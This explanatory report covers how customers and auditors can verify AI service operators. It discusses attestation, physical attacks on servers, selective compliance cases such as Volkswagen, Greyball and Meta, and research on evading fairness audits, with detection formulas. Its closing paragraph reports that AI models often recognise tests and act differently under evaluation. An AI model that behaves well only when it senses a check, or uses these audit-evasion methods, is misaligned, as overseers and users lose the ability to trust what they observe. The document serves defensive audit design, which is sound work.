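An operator that used a cheaper model would be easier to catch, because it would have to invent the results of most blocks. A hidden system prompt could still go undetected unless the customer knew all the text the model received, since the calculations would be correct for that text. AFTUNE also doesn't hide the request from the operator or show that the operator deletes it.

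A zero-knowledge proof could verify the whole calculation without special hardware. It proves mathematically that the operator ran a particular model on a particular input, without revealing the model's weights. But Jin and colleagues report that producing such proofs with current systems takes thousands of times as much computation as running the model normally. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one system added up to 15 minutes per token. At that rate, a 200-token answer could take 50 hours.

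| Method | What it can show | What the user still has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Which software is running | The hardware, and whoever inspected the software | Varies by system |
| CORDE | What user data left the protected server | The hardware, the logging code and the operator's wish to avoid exposure | 0.44% more time on agent tasks |
| AFTUNE | Whether the checked parts of a calculation were correct | The hardware that repeats them | Modest, according to Jin and colleagues |
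| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the whole calculation was correct | The mathematics and the proof software | Thousands of times normal computation |

Faster proofs would help customers check which model they are getting, but would not protect their privacy, because an operator could produce a valid proof of an answer and still keep a copy of the question.

### When the operator owns the building

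People with physical access to a server have defeated attestation on current chips. Chip makers exclude such attacks from their guarantees, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms for its own processors. The operator of an AI service often owns both the servers and the building, so it can work on a machine for as long as it likes without a customer seeing. If it defeated the hardware's protections, a phone might accept an attestation for approved software while the server ran something else.

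To guard against physical attacks, Apple takes detailed images of each server's components, seals the machine with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre, where an independent observer monitors the process. These precautions help against thieves, dishonest employees and suppliers who tamper with the hardware. They offer less protection against Apple itself, which designs the chips, issues the certificates and organises the inspections.

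Running the service in Google's data centres divides this power between Google and Apple. Google has the machines, but Apple decides which software its devices will trust, and attestation of sensitive components depends on hardware from at least two companies. Google would have to defeat more than one chip to deceive Apple's devices without Apple's help. If Apple and Google worked together, this division would protect users much less.

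In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari judged none of them adequate against an operator with the resources of a powerful state. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and a second person rechecked only seven.

The protection is much stronger against an operator's mistakes. An engineer can't just turn on extra logging in Private Cloud Compute, because the servers have no general logging tool and phones reject software that isn't in the transparency log. An operator that cuts corners would have to add the altered software to that log and risk someone noticing.

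An operator set on deceiving users could also change the phone's software. Apple, for example, writes the program that checks the servers and could release an update that skips the check. Dittmar and colleagues' findings apply only to the versions they examined, so someone would have to repeat the analysis after each update. A checking program from an independent developer would reduce users' dependence on Apple, but Apple offers no public interface through which such a program could send requests to Private Cloud Compute.

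## Operators who recognise a check and behave well only then

With remote attestation, a device can check the server before every request, so an operator can't behave well only when it expects a check. Most other checks cover only a small sample of what a service does. An operator that can recognise the sample can behave well there and cheat elsewhere. This is called selective compliance, and companies have used similar tactics outside AI.

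### Volkswagen, Uber and Meta

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

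Uber used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally, The New York Times revealed in March 2017. Clues included credit cards linked to police credit unions and users repeatedly opening the app near government offices. The officials then saw imaginary cars in the app or could not get a ride. Uber first said that the program refused rides to people who broke its terms of service, including opponents who worked with officials on "stings". Days later, it said it would stop using Greyball against regulators.

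In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams on Facebook and Instagram. According to a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Eventually, their searches found nothing for four days in a row. Japan did not introduce the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared. Meta also compiled similar keyword lists for other countries.

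Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Meta's case differs from Volkswagen's because the deletions were real, but they made the searches a poor measure of how many scam ads remained. If the regulators' search terms matched 10% of scam ads, deleting that 10% would empty the search results and leave the other 90% running.

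Volkswagen's software recognised test conditions, Greyball recognised people, and Meta's staff predicted the questions. An AI operator could do all three, because it sees the account, the connection and the full text of every message.

### Why one channel is not enough

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) considered an auditor who can question a system only through an interface the operator provides for audits. The system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite someone to a job interview. The auditor divides the acceptance rate for women by the rate for men, and passes the operator if the ratio is at least 80%. The operator knows the questions and how the auditor will calculate the ratio.

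They proved that such an audit cannot expose a dishonest operator. The operator sends the real system's answers if they would pass, and otherwise looks for a set of answers that would. Such a set must exist, because otherwise even a perfectly fair operator would fail and the audit would be pointless. The auditor has nothing to compare the answers with. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the operator can do the same with any number of them.

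The proof assumes that the operator knows the questions and the scoring method, and that the auditor has no other evidence about the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions of their own doesn't tell the operator that they are a test. But an operator can learn both the questions and the scoring method of a popular checking tool. LLMmap, for example, identifies models with a fixed set of questions, so a dishonest reseller could send only those questions to the genuine model. A tool that drew its questions at random from a large, changing collection would be harder to recognise.

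### Replacing the model after the audit

An operator could also answer an audit honestly and replace the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assuming that the auditor could repeat the old questions later. The new model therefore had to give the same answers to those questions, but could answer all others differently.

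How much protection an audit gives depends on how flexible the model is. If a model follows one simple rule, changing how it treats people outside the audit also changes some of the audited answers, but a very flexible model can memorise those answers and follow a different rule for everyone else.

Suppose that the auditor asked about 10% of the women and 10% of the men. If the new model can give any combination of answers, it could accept all the remaining men and none of the remaining women, or the reverse. The difference between the two acceptance rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range with this width:

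2 − (0.10 + 0.10) = 1.8

That is 180 percentage points out of a possible 200. The result depends only on the share of each group that the auditor asked about, so no method of choosing questions can do better than picking the same number at random.

Real models are less flexible than this. Godinot and colleagues tested four common types, from simple linear models to large collections of decision trees, on data about students, criminal defendants and people's incomes. More flexible models generally left more room for changes after the audit, though less so on the defendant data. Choosing the settings that were hardest to audit instead of the most accurate ones usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

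That figure compares the most accurate model possible under each choice of settings. A model that was treating people unfairly might be less accurate. On the two larger data sets, the most accurate settings also left little room for manipulation, so an operator that wanted only the most accurate model would usually be easy to audit.

The tests did not include language models, which are far more flexible. A chatbot's answers also vary by chance, so an auditor who repeats a question and gets a different answer cannot conclude that the model has changed.

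### How few answers an operator has to change

Suppose an auditor asks a lender's system about 200 men and 200 women. It approves 130 of the men (65%) and 100 of the women (50%), a gap of 15 percentage points. The auditor tolerates a gap of 5 points, so the lender has to hide 10. Changing one woman's refusal to an approval raises the women's rate by half a point, so 20 changes are enough.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, proved a general minimum that gives the same result:

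(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group = (0.15 − 0.05) × 200 = 20

Each change has more effect on the rate of a smaller group. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, a lender could hide the same 10 points with four changes. An auditor who wants to make cheating harder should therefore ask about similar numbers from each group.

### Checking whether the answers are plausible

An auditor who knows the correct answers to some questions may notice when an operator has changed its answers to pass an audit. For example, a lender that approves 20 extra women to pass may approve some who obviously can't repay. In Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues' *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor has a set of cases with known correct answers and flags an operator that gets too many wrong.

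The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because an operator that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can look for a set of answers that is both plausible and fair. A public data set therefore does not protect against an operator willing to cheat.

Secret cases help, but often not enough. In simulations using US census data and photographs of celebrities, the operator's changes could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then varied the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases and measured the largest gap the operator could hide. With larger audits, that gap fell to zero in only one of four settings, where the system judged whether a person was smiling. That task is easy enough for the auditor to set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, even an honest operator's model makes more mistakes, so a dishonest operator can hide its changes among them.

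The method also fails if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because an operator can then remove the gap from its own answers without making them less accurate. With a chatbot, the method would be most useful for questions with a definite answer, such as the price of a particular flight. It would help much less with a hotel recommendation, because several hotels may be reasonable choices.

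### Comparing the audit with ordinary use

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen compared its cars' emissions in the laboratory with those on the road. In an updated version of their 2023 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors of AI systems similarly check some of the answers they receive in an audit against those from the service that ordinary people use. They cite differences that researchers found during the 2024 European Parliament elections between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. ProPublica's volunteers provided a similar check when they found political ads missing from Facebook's archive.

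Two sources may disagree even if the operator is honest. In one simulation, the audit interface stated each person's gender but the public service showed only their name. The auditor had to guess the gender from the name and was right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, wrong guesses alone would produce about seven mismatches:

127 × 0.058 ≈ 7.4

The auditor should therefore suspect manipulation only if there are clearly more than seven. The system in the simulation predicted whether people had high incomes, and gave positive answers for women only 24% as often as for men. The operator could pass the audit by changing about 32% of the negative answers for women to positive ones. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the auditor detected these changes 70% of the time. The paper's formula gives a detection rate of almost 100% for the same inputs, so the 70% is only a rough guide.

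The auditor also needs an independent estimate of how often the guesses are wrong, because an operator who supplied the estimate could exaggerate the error rate and blame wrong guesses for every mismatch.

Even a reliable mismatch doesn't show that the operator meant to deceive. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) note that scientists found inconsistencies in data Meta gave them, and that critics found that Facebook's algorithm differed before and during a study of polarisation. An error or an ordinary update can cause such differences. But a mismatch still shows that the audit did not represent the service accurately, which is enough reason not to rely on it.

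An operator can defeat the comparison by recognising the auditor on the public service too. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change internet addresses and imitate ordinary users, which would make them harder, but not impossible, to recognise.

### Questions with known answers

A canary in an audit is a question for which the auditor already knows the operator's honest answer. The auditor might have asked it earlier through the public service, for instance. If the answer changes during the audit, the operator may have altered it. Godinot and colleagues give this formula for the chance of catching at least one altered canary:

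1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

Here n is the number of audit questions, m is the number of answers the operator changes, and k is the number of canaries. q is the probability that the operator does not recognise a canary. If q is 1, the calculation is the same as for the test requests that owners send to an agent registry.

In the lending example, the operator changes 20 of 400 answers. If it recognises 20% of the canaries, the chance of catching it is 18% with five canaries, 56% with 20 and 87% with 50.

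The auditor can improve these odds by choosing canaries where changes are most likely. The lender refused 100 women and changed 20 of those refusals. If all 20 canaries were women it had refused, the chance of catching it would rise to:

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 20 / 100)^20 ≈ 0.97

But a lender that expected this could refuse 20 of the men it would normally approve and leave the women's answers unchanged. The auditor would then also need some canaries among approved men.

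Canaries also work only if the known answers are the operator's own. Godinot and colleagues suggest that an auditor could instead pay people to supply the answers, but an honest mistake by the system could then look like manipulation. With a chatbot, even the operator's own answers are unreliable for comparison because they vary from one attempt to the next. The auditor would have to ask each canary question many times before and during the audit, and the repetition could reveal which questions are canaries.

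### Hiding which questions count

Godinot and colleagues also designed an audit that prevents the operator from knowing which answers the auditor will read:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of questions, perhaps 2,000.
2. The operator answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so it can't change them later without detection.
3. The auditor picks 400 questions at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones they are.

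The last step uses private information retrieval. To fetch one record, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in that record's position and a 0 everywhere else. The operator's computer multiplies each record by the matching entry and adds up the results without decrypting the list. The unwanted records become zeros, so the total is the requested record, which only the auditor can decrypt. In the researchers' tests, a retrieval from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds. The auditor still sees only 400 answers, so the operator reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit.

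Suppose the 2,000 questions concern 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with the same approval rates as before. To reduce the gap from 15 points to 5 across the whole set, the lender now has to change 100 answers instead of 20. The canaries' chance of success depends on the percentage of answers changed, which is still 5%.

The benefit comes from the lender's uncertainty about the sample. If the lender reduces the overall gap to exactly 5 points, it will fail about half the time, because a random sample will show a larger gap. It can improve its chances of passing by removing the whole gap, which takes 150 changes, or 7.5% of the answers. Twenty canaries would then have a 71% chance of catching the lender, compared with 56% in the ordinary audit.

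The sample must also be large enough that honest operators rarely fail by chance. With 200 people in each group and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a lender with no gap would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for operators trying to hide half of their gap. The table shows four of their seven cases, with 50 canaries in each audit:

| Prediction and groups compared | Gap before cheating | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden questions |
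|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| Reoffending, by gender | 14.8 points | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions roughly doubled the lowest detection rates, because the calculation assumed that the operator would remove its whole gap to be safe. The smallest gap was still unlikely to be detected, because the operator could hide it by changing very few answers.

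The operator also knows the full set of 2,000 questions, so it could use a fairer model for that set and a different one for its customers. The protocol works only if the operator cooperates, which a regulator may be able to require but an individual user can't.

### What ordinary users add

Users can hide their checks among ordinary conversations without the operator's help. If a researcher might later examine any conversation, the operator doesn't know which ones to treat carefully. Godinot and colleagues (2024) cite research finding that users made most of the recent discoveries of problematic behaviour by algorithms.

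The safest approach is to choose what to check after the service has answered. A user could save every conversation for a month, then test 50 at random. The choice can't affect the answers because they already exist. Aumann and Lindell's protocol works for the same reason.

Some tests are easier to hide in normal use than others. A user with a trusted copy of an open-weight model could apply a test like API-TAIL to answers they had already received during normal use, if they had calibrated it for that kind of request. Other tests send the single letter "x" every hour or ask for 80 random strings. Few customers do either, so an operator could recognise these patterns and use the advertised model only for them. Several hundred nearly identical matched questions about a flight would also look unusual coming from the same account, even though each looks ordinary by itself.

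Operators will sometimes mistake an ordinary customer for a checker, but these mistakes barely reduce how often they can cheat. Suppose a service has a million conversations, 1,000 of which are checks. The operator recognises 99% of the checks and mistakes 1% of the ordinary conversations for checks. It behaves well in 990 checks and 9,990 ordinary conversations, and can still cheat in almost 99% of the total. Only ten checks could detect the misconduct, compared with 500 if the operator recognised just half of the checks.

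An operator that mistakes an ordinary customer for someone running a check loses little, because it merely gives that customer the service they paid for. False alarms do more harm to users, who lose credibility when they wrongly accuse an honest operator. Users therefore gain more from making checks look ordinary than from adding a few more that the operator can easily recognise.

### When the operator recognises the person

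Even an ordinary question may come from an account that the operator knows belongs to a journalist or researcher. Facebook knew which accounts belonged to the researchers behind Ad Observer and disabled them. An AI operator could instead leave such accounts open and give them better service, which would be much harder to notice.

A paid account usually comes with a name and a payment card, and Uber used payment cards to help find officials. A chatbot's memory can also reveal what someone does for a living, because people discuss their work with it. Identity checks make it harder to start again with a new account, as researchers who set up test accounts on X found.

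Volunteers with no connection to research are harder to single out, especially if they use their existing accounts. An operator might identify some of them from a browser extension or a shared list of questions, so the volunteers should vary their wording and ask at different times. This makes the results harder to compare, since answers can change with the wording or the time of day. If a service hid who was making each request, as Apple's relay is designed to do, the operator would find it harder to behave well only when being checked.

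A group could also test for selective compliance directly by sending the same questions at the same time from the accounts of well-known researchers and ordinary volunteers. But these people also differ in their interests and past conversations, which might explain any difference in the answers. A better comparison would use matched accounts and add a sentence such as "I'm reviewing chatbots for a consumer magazine" to a randomly chosen half of the messages. The other half could mention an unrelated job.

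If the supposed reviewers consistently got better answers, the service would be responding to signs of a check. The operator might not have arranged this, because models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If both halves got equally good answers, the operator might be treating everyone well, or it might have recognised all the accounts.
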